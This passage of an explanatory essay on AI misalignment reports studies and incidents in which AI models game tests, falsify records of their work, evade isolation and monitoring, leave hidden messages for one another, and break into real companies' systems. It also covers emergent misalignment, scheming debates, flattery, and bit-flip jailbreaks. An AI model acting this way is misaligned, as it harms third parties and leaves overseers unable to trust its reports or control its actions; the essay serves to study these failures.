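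Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether a program that runs to the right has a goal at all. The test compares two explanations of the program's path. Either the program is heading for some destination, or it has a fixed reaction to whatever is in front of it. They count the program as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the path more probable. They tried this with artificial paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. This is a more exact way to distinguish a wrong goal from something like a jammed display. However, they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. This rules it out for the language models in later experiments.

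### From insecure code to general malice

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that resembles a machine acquiring a harmful goal. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and sometimes declared that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this behavior emergent misalignment. Nature published a version of the paper in 2026.

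*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational reason for it. The code in the educational examples was just as insecure, so the security holes can't be the whole explanation. The model seems to have learned something from the circumstances in which the assistant supplied them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it isn't limited to code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After being trained on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o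 answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also trained a different model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. When they gave high scores to wrong answers, o3-mini became broadly misaligned too. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect the scores only strengthened a general tendency the model already had.

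Emergent misalignment combines the two problems that Langosco and colleagues separate, a wrong reward and a wrong generalization from training. The researchers deliberately rewarded the model for bad advice, and it generalized to suggesting bank robbery to people who needed money, which nobody had rewarded.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on. On this view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate villains, because a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give such advice, and the model then answers other questions as a villain would. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can recognise as ideas or styles, and looked for features that became more active after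 the bad fine-tuning. The most influential one responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they turned it down in the misaligned models, the malicious answers largely disappeared.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four other models. Turning up a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the influential features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The search doesn't single out robots, and stories about any kind of villain could have had the same effect, so it doesn't show that stories like *R.U.R.* in particular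 taught machines to turn on people.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation by characters. They measured how close each of 822 questions was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. When they simply instructed a model to play an evil character, they found no such relationship. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

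This is good evidence that emergent misalignment is less uniform than talk of an evil persona suggests. It is weaker evidence against personas themselves, because a malicious persona learned from medical advice might well appear most often when someone asks for something like medical advice. Distance predicts which questions will get malicious answers, but it doesn't explain why the answers are malicious instead of just careless. Li and colleagues also used another AI model to score malice, and its scores correlated only moderately with a person's (about 0.6).

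Measurement is a general weakness of this research. Most studies reuse a small set of questions from the original paper, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A model that has only become less competent can also look malicious. The researchers measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

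The effect is easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Prevention can also be simple. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned.

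Reassuring test results may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts. Such a model would resemble one deliberately trained to have a backdoor, although its developers would have been trying to make it safer.

### Cheating on coding tests

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose. A careful company wouldn't do that, but it might easily reward cheating by accident. Developers often train a model to write code by rewarding it when the code passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. It might stop the program before the tests run, or write the expected answers into the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the boat in the lagoon was another example of it.

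In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. Then they trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, which had weaknesses it could exploit. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests that had little to do with passing coding exercises. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, though its training had rewarded none of this.

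Outsiders couldn't exactly repeat the experiment because the model and the tasks were private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK's AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. For comparison, they gave some models the same training with the cheats disabled. All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described the cheats but prohibited their use. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent.

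One of their most misaligned models, a version of Olmo 3, had an average rate of 12.8% over six tests, but most of that came from one test. In that test, the model works for a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model has the chance to frame somebody. It did so 65% of the time. Its average over the other five tests was 2.4%.

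In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama 3.3. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could earn a reward only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, got almost the opposite result. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wider variety of tasks and let them discover the cheats on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and at one point replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success. Yet training made essentially no difference to either model's results on the six tests from Anthropic's study. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the models during training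 that cheating was evil, but the models still cheated and didn't become more malicious in general.

| Models | How they learned about the cheats | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Instructions or invented documents | Strong, in many tests |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Instructions, invented documents or both | Inconsistent, often in one or two tests |
| Llama 3.3 | Instructions, in some runs after invented documents | Clear increase |
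| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Their own trial and error | Almost none |

The source of the cheats may therefore matter. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that invented documents about cheating could lead a model to treat it as a single trait associated with malice, while a model that works out dozens of different tricks may just learn a set of separate techniques. They doubt that the choice of models is the main explanation, since both of theirs became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* did find differences between models. GPT-OSS models that had trained on some cheats became more likely to use new ones whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

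Cheating may also lead to malice less often than the published studies suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's article claims that several private attempts to produce the effect with reinforcement learning failed and went unpublished. This is hard to check, but it would be unsurprising, because researchers have less reason to write a paper about a model that only cheats at coding.

The most direct remedy is to fix the tests so that they don't reward cheating. Anthropic's researchers found that this worked, as did more varied safety training. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it doesn't misbehave more widely. This makes some sense if a model learns from what its actions imply about its character, since cheating with permission doesn't imply a bad one. The educational reason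 for writing insecure code may have had the same effect.

Jose and Stastny confirmed that inoculation prompting works on Llama 3.3, where it reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their own models. Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the same attitude towards cheating in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented it as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, even under pressure to change its answer. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents.

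### Consistent and erratic failures

These models misbehave only some of the time, so it isn't obvious whether they have a harmful goal or are just unreliable. Hägele and colleagues offer a way to measure part of the difference by splitting error into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next.

Suppose two hospital planners each choose a plan 10 times for each of 10 groups of patients, and plan A is always right. The steady planner picks plan C every time for two of the groups and plan A every time for the others. The erratic planner picks plan C 2 times out of 10 for every group. If each wrong choice counts as an error of 1, bias² for a group is the square of the proportion of wrong choices, and variance is the remaining error. For each of the erratic planner's groups, bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and variance is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16.

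| | Steady planner | Erratic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices | 20 out of 100 | 20 out of 100 |
| Average bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance as a share of error | 0 | 0.8 |

The planners are wrong equally often, but the erratic one is easier to improve. If the hospital runs it five times for each decision and takes the most common answer, its error rate drops from 20% to about 6%. The steady planner gives the same answer all five times, so the two unlucky groups still get plan C.

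As well as testing existing models, Hägele and colleagues trained small ones to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If more capable systems develop the same way, they may fail more often by pursuing the right goal erratically than by steadily pursuing a wrong one. But these models had perfect examples to imitate, whereas a coding model rewarded for cheating does not.

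A failure can also be systematic when most of the error is variance. A fine-tuned model that answered every question maliciously in 20% of attempts would have the same figures as the erratic planner, with 80% of its error in variance. Yet its malicious answers might have much in common, and turning down one internal feature might remove most of them. The measure shows how repeatable a failure is. To find out whether a goal is causing it, researchers still have to change the circumstances and see how the system adapts, as Langosco and colleagues did when they let their program walk through the wall.

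### Objections and replies

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, criticised the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a 2020 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that even if the orthogonality thesis is true, developers may be unlikely to build a capable system with a bad goal, because in practice a system's abilities and goals develop together during training. Developers would usually notice bad behaviour and change the training before the system became powerful.

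The CoinRun experiment is partial evidence against Garfinkel's argument. The program's abilities and its apparent goal developed together, and it looked perfect throughout training, but only its abilities carried over to the new levels. Once the researchers knew about the problem, though, placing the coin at random in a few training levels largely solved it, as Garfinkel would probably expect. His argument is strongest for failures that show up in ordinary testing, and weakest for the kind of system that worried Hubinger and colleagues, which behaves well because it detects that it is in training.

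Other critics attack the claim that such a system is likely. One argument for the claim is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, in which we should expect an X if there are many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith discussed such an argument in his 2023 report on scheming, by which he meant an AI system deceiving people during training to gain power later. The argument is that almost any goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that earn high rewards, which may mean that training will probably produce a schemer.

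Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks. Networks often do well on new data, but counting would lead us to expect them to fail, because far more possible networks memorise their training data than learn the underlying pattern. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely, since training is much more likely to produce some networks than others.

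Carlsmith had defended a "hazy" version of the argument, not the simple one. The hazy version gives the count some weight without treating every possibility as equally likely. He compares it to guessing which restaurant someone went to when you know little about their tastes. A person who tries to be neutral will often give a high probability to something that turns out to be false, but it isn't clear what else they should do. He also asks what probability people should have given to memorisation before they knew how networks behave.

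The coin experiment suggests that Belrose and Pope are right about counting but that this is not very comforting. At least three goals fitted the training levels: get the coin, reach the wall and go right. If each had been equally likely, different training runs should have produced different goals. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across runs, so the training method evidently favoured some goals over others, but not the one the researchers wanted. Someone who merely counted the possible goals would not have predicted this, and neither would someone confident that training tends to find the intended pattern.

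*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who claim that current training methods would give powerful AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that such systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay objects that they offer an analogy with evolution but no testable theory. The recent experiments do show that training can produce goals or tendencies nobody asked for, but the tendencies in emergent misalignment are not especially alien. A model that recommends bank robbery and calls for enslaving humanity sounds like a fictional villain, which fits the web documents that Vetter and colleagues found.

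In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) question the evidence that AI systems scheme against their developers. They compare studies of scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the studies of scheming.

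This criticism applies to some of the work on learned goals more than to the rest. Golechha and colleagues print alarming transcripts, but they say they picked them by hand, and they also give rates and comparisons with models that could not cheat. Jose and Stastny repeated their training four or five times in each condition. Such precautions make it fairly clear that training on bad examples or cheating can change a model's behaviour well outside the original task, but they don't establish that the model is covertly pursuing its own plan. Even when the experiments are careful, a word like "persona" encourages the over-interpretation that Summerfield and colleagues warn about, because readers can easily take a feature that responds to villains' speech as evidence that the model itself has a villain's character.

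## Bugs, hardware faults and misconfigured tests, 2019–2026

Unlike the researchers who deliberately trained models on insecure code and bad medical advice, a team at OpenAI rewarded a model for bad behaviour by accident in 2019. They made the same kind of error that makes the hospital planner choose the deadliest plan.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models to continue a piece of text in a cheerful tone. People picked the best of several continuations, and a second network learned to predict their preferences. Training then pushed the language model towards a high score, which had two parts:

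score = rating − β × distance

The rating comes from the second network. The distance (a KL divergence) measures how far the model's writing has moved from the original model's, and β sets how much the distance counts. Without the distance term, the model might start producing odd strings of words that the second network rates highly.

A bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would produce gibberish, since the model would earn points for moving away from ordinary language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the distance term, and the two reversals presumably cancelled out for that term, because the model kept writing fluently. The table shows the effect with invented numbers and β set to 0.1.

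| Continuation | Rating | Distance | Correct score | Whole score reversed | Score with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Obscene but fluent | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that reversed the reward, so that a language model was trained to write what human raters liked least. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line, so that any rater could halt a training run that was going wrong.

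This is a small, real example of the reversed sign that Yampolskiy blamed on hackers. A coding mistake can produce a system that competently pursues the opposite of its makers' goal. The mistake had this effect here only because both signs changed together. If the distance term had kept pushing the wrong way, the output would have been useless and fairly harmless.

The same paper also describes a specification error. The team trained models to summarise news articles and told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. One model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons. The copying did keep the summaries accurate (29 out of 30 in a small check). This error was harder to spot than the one that produced obscene text, because the summaries looked like a success until the team studied where the sentences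 came from.

### Two faulty updates

Six years later OpenAI was still training models on people's ratings, and a mistake in that training reached the public. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

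OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while user ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer totals 8 and the flattering one 8.5, so training starts to favour flattery.

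GPT-4o's sycophancy was a specification error, since there is no sign that the code did anything its developers hadn't intended. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests that the company used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the test and trial results. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same clicks that had gone into the reward. In 1979, officers could compare a false missile warning with sensors that didn't depend on the faulty computers. The expert testers were OpenAI's closest equivalent to those sensors.

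By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day, so the faulty version was in use for up to five days. Wiener had hoped that people could keep a machine working as intended by correcting it, but some of the corrections that users gave GPT-4o through their clicks made it worse.

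Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on the social network X. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) traces the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July.

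The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes a statement in which xAI said the update was active for 16 hours. The update ran outdated code that made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including those with extremist views. The statement listed some of the instructions in this code, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Running the old code may have been a bug, but somebody had written those instructions on purpose.

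xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, tests of the model alone would have missed it, and Grok was mostly echoing the posts around it. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be partly right, since hostile posts might have set off tendencies the model had already learned. xAI could test this by showing the same posts to the same model with the corrected code.

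### Faulty chips and flipped bits

None of these three failures began with a hardware fault, but such faults do happen while companies train AI systems. In silent data corruption, for example, a chip produces a wrong result and reports no error. In *Cores that Don't Count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few unreliable processor cores per several thousand machines.

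Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, so even rare faults turn up regularly. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Software bugs caused 54 of them, and silent data corruption caused six, or one every nine days. That is roughly one per chip every 400 years. In its *Gemini* report (2023), Google similarly expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. The true rates may be higher, because these figures include only faults that somebody noticed.

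Google isolated faulty parts partly by repeating computations under identical conditions and looking for differences. In 2001, Yudkowsky had recommended using hardware that makes computations repeatable in this way.

Jeffrey Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied these faults by comparing training on computers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service with training on healthy ones. Most errors changed individual calculations only slightly, but they could leave a model with different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in its training loss.

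Different weights matter a little, because systems that score equally well in training can have different goals. A chip fault could conceivably change which goal a model learns, but so could changing the order of the training data, and there is no obvious reason why a random fault would make a harmful goal more likely.

In a finished model, a flipped bit changes one weight among billions. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the size (as a power of two) and seven for finer detail. The table shows every possible single-bit flip for a weight of 0.02.

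| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| The sign bit | −0.02 |
| Any of the 7 detail bits | Between 0.016 and 0.028 |
| Any of 5 size bits | 0.01 or less |
| Either of 2 other size bits | 0.08 or 0.32 |
| The top size bit | About 7 followed by 36 zeros |

Fifteen of the 16 flips leave the weight small, and one slightly wrong number among billions usually makes little difference. The remaining flip makes the weight so large that it dominates the others, and the model will probably produce nonsense. A fault would have to change many weights in a coordinated way to reverse the model's goal, because no single number stores that goal.

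Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan found in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) that flipping 100 random bits in an image classifier reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. When they chose the bits to do as much damage as possible, flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Random guessing among its 1,000 categories would have scored the same, so even the worst flips made the network useless rather than giving it a new purpose.

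That network stored its weights as small whole numbers, which have no exponent bits. Networks that use the more common floating-point format can be more fragile. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Sanghyun Hong and colleagues found that for 40–50% of the weights in a network, flipping one particular bit could reduce accuracy by more than 10%. If each of those weights has one such bit out of 32, about one random flip in 70 would do this much damage, though the damage is still a loss of ability.

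Deliberate bit flips can have a more coherent effect than random ones. Zachary Coalson and colleagues (2024) report in *PrisonBreak* that between 5 and 25 chosen flips were enough to make language models with billions of weights stop refusing harmful requests. A model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, has 112 billion bits. Random flips from cosmic rays are very unlikely to hit a set that works, so a saboteur who can choose the bits is a much greater danger.

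Yampolskiy's single friendly bit has a modern counterpart in the training program rather than in the weights. The sign of the reward takes up one bit, and Ziegler and colleagues saw what can happen when a bug reverses it. A random fault could also flip the sign, but it would have to hit that bit among all the memory in use, and the program would have to keep using the corrupted value long enough to affect what the model learned.

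### Simulated targets that were real

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Companies run these tests to learn what a model could do if someone misused it, so they switch off some of its usual safeguards.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a version of its model Claude had got into real systems. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that this was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,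 the firm that provided the tests.

| Model | How it reached a real target | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of company data | Carried on |
| Mythos 5 | It published harmful software on a public site | The software ran on 15 systems and took a security company's login details | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
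| Unreleased research model | It looked for other targets online when it couldn't reach the fictional one | Got into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment mostly fits, because the models were working from incorrect information, like the hospital planner with gaps in its records. It can be tested by checking whether the models act differently when given better information.

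The models accidentally faced something like this test. The research model stopped attacking when it worked out that its target was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system and carried on, although in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

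Anthropic's description is therefore most convincing for the research model and least convincing for Opus 4.7. A model that recognises a real company and keeps attacking it is knowingly causing harm that its developer didn't intend, which fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from this because the three models faced different situations.

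The human error also lasted a long time, as the earliest incidents took place in April and Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack on 21 July and published a technical report on it in August. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden text, or flag. The agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag in any other way.

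OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. But the agents all fetched software from one shared internal service, where they could leave messages, and flaws in the service let them reach the internet. Many of the tasks were also unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

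OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

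According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained login details and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also misused accounts or computing space belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI says its own customers' data wasn't affected.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how they had got the flag. Early accounts said instead that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August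 report still describes them as trying to find solutions online.

About 700 agents attacked a company to get round that check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

The investigators inferred these motives from the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked, in which the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, though many of these thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag they weren't supposed to have. At least one agent refused, and described the activity as malicious in reasoning quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent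 investigation of agents’ behavior*.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

These conclusions should be treated with some caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for a person to read in full. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse the transcripts. Its analysis contained mistakes and tended to reflect the agents' point of view. The investigators couldn't question the research model that had led the attack, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*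 (2026) notes that their work covered only a short period. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that the law should require independent investigations if companies won't allow them on better terms.

The disagreement about the agents' motive makes little difference to Hugging Face, which suffered the same intrusion either way, but it affects which precautions might have worked. If the agents were trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better might have stopped them. If they were trying to learn how they were scored, OpenAI might have done more good by telling them truthfully, though that would have given them an easy way to cheat.

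### Human error and the agents' aims

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says that around 26 May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided not to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They replaced it and closed the flaws they knew about, but the people leading the response didn't realise how important the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July.

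After OpenAI removed the old messages and blocked the old routes to the internet, agents found a new way to leave messages and a new route out within about two days. This is the best evidence that human error is only part of the explanation. The agents adapted their methods to pass the test, so they behaved more like the planner with a reversed score than the one with a jammed display.

That aim didn't include any wish to hurt Hugging Face. The agents were much more like Omohundro's chess robot, which steals computers because they help it win. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators gave a personal view, similarly suggests that communicating with others, hiding information and influencing the scorer may be useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete a task. The investigator considers the incident a major warning, and possibly the last one people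 will get.

The agents' determination to pass by any means came partly from earlier human errors. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had often been given tasks they couldn't complete as intended, because a tool was missing or something was badly set up. One task was to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent broke out of its limits to change the time and was rewarded for doing so. Both this kind of behaviour and cheating became more common during training.

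Agents learned from the faulty tasks in training to look for ways around the rules, and in July such tasks also gave them a reason to use what they had learned. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is hard to accept in full, because the company's own report shows that the main elements had been present for two months, though the particular combination may have been rare.

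CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report says that the company now regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), likewise calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That seems right, and it differs notably from Anthropic's verdict on its own models. Most of Claude's runs went wrong because the instructions were false. OpenAI's agents also had a false belief, in their case about the scoring, but they were already looking for a way to cheat, and correcting the belief would only have removed their reason to attack Hugging Face.

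OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and software its customers normally get can reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. If 700 agents would otherwise join an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 7. That is a large improvement, but in July one agent's message was enough to start the main exchange that the others joined.

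## AI systems made harmful on purpose, 2016–2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers, though nobody at either company wanted them to. A year earlier, a group of spies had used one of Anthropic's models to do this on purpose. People who want an AI system to do harm can use an ordinary system for a harmful job, give it a harmful standing instruction, or train a harmful aim into the model.

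| Method | What changes in the system | Who can do it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | Nothing | Any user | Close the account |
| Harmful instruction | The text that tells the model how to behave | Whoever runs the system | Delete the text |
| Built-in aim | The model's weights | Whoever can influence its training | Retrain it, which may not work |

Using an AI system to do harm is deliberate misuse, and building a harmful aim into it is malicious design. Giving it a standing instruction to do harm falls between the two, because the instruction changes what the system tries to do but doesn't change the model.

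### Two early warnings

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, complained that none of the hundreds of papers on making machines safe explained how somebody might make one dangerous on purpose. They wanted to publish AI's weaknesses so that others could fix them, as computer security researchers do, though they left out details that would help an attacker.

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent machine. Most want an advantage over somebody else. Armies want dominance, companies want a monopoly, and criminals want to avoid blame. Only doomsday cults, and perhaps people who hope to commit "suicide by AI", would want a catastrophe for its own sake. Pistono and Yampolskiy think wanting to control other people is reason enough to build such a machine, a view close to Bostrom's worry about a small group choosing a superintelligence's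 goals.

Many of the steps Pistono and Yampolskiy described for making a harmful AI, such as skipping tests or putting the machine in charge of power stations, reverse ordinary safety advice. A careless builder might take the same steps, but only a malicious one would set out to prevent oversight, perhaps by spreading doubt about the dangers or bribing one small country to stay out of a treaty that every other country had signed. Pistono and Yampolskiy also distrusted secret code because outsiders can't inspect it. But they conceded that publishing code would let people with little skill turn a safe system into a dangerous one, and they didn't know how to resolve this.

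In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) looked at attacks that might be possible within about five years. They argued that AI would make attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. One of their examples is fraud by tailored email. Suppose each message costs $40 in labor, and one in 200 brings in $5,000. The average message brings in $25, so the fraudster loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $1, he makes an average profit of $24 a message and has a reason to send as many as he can.

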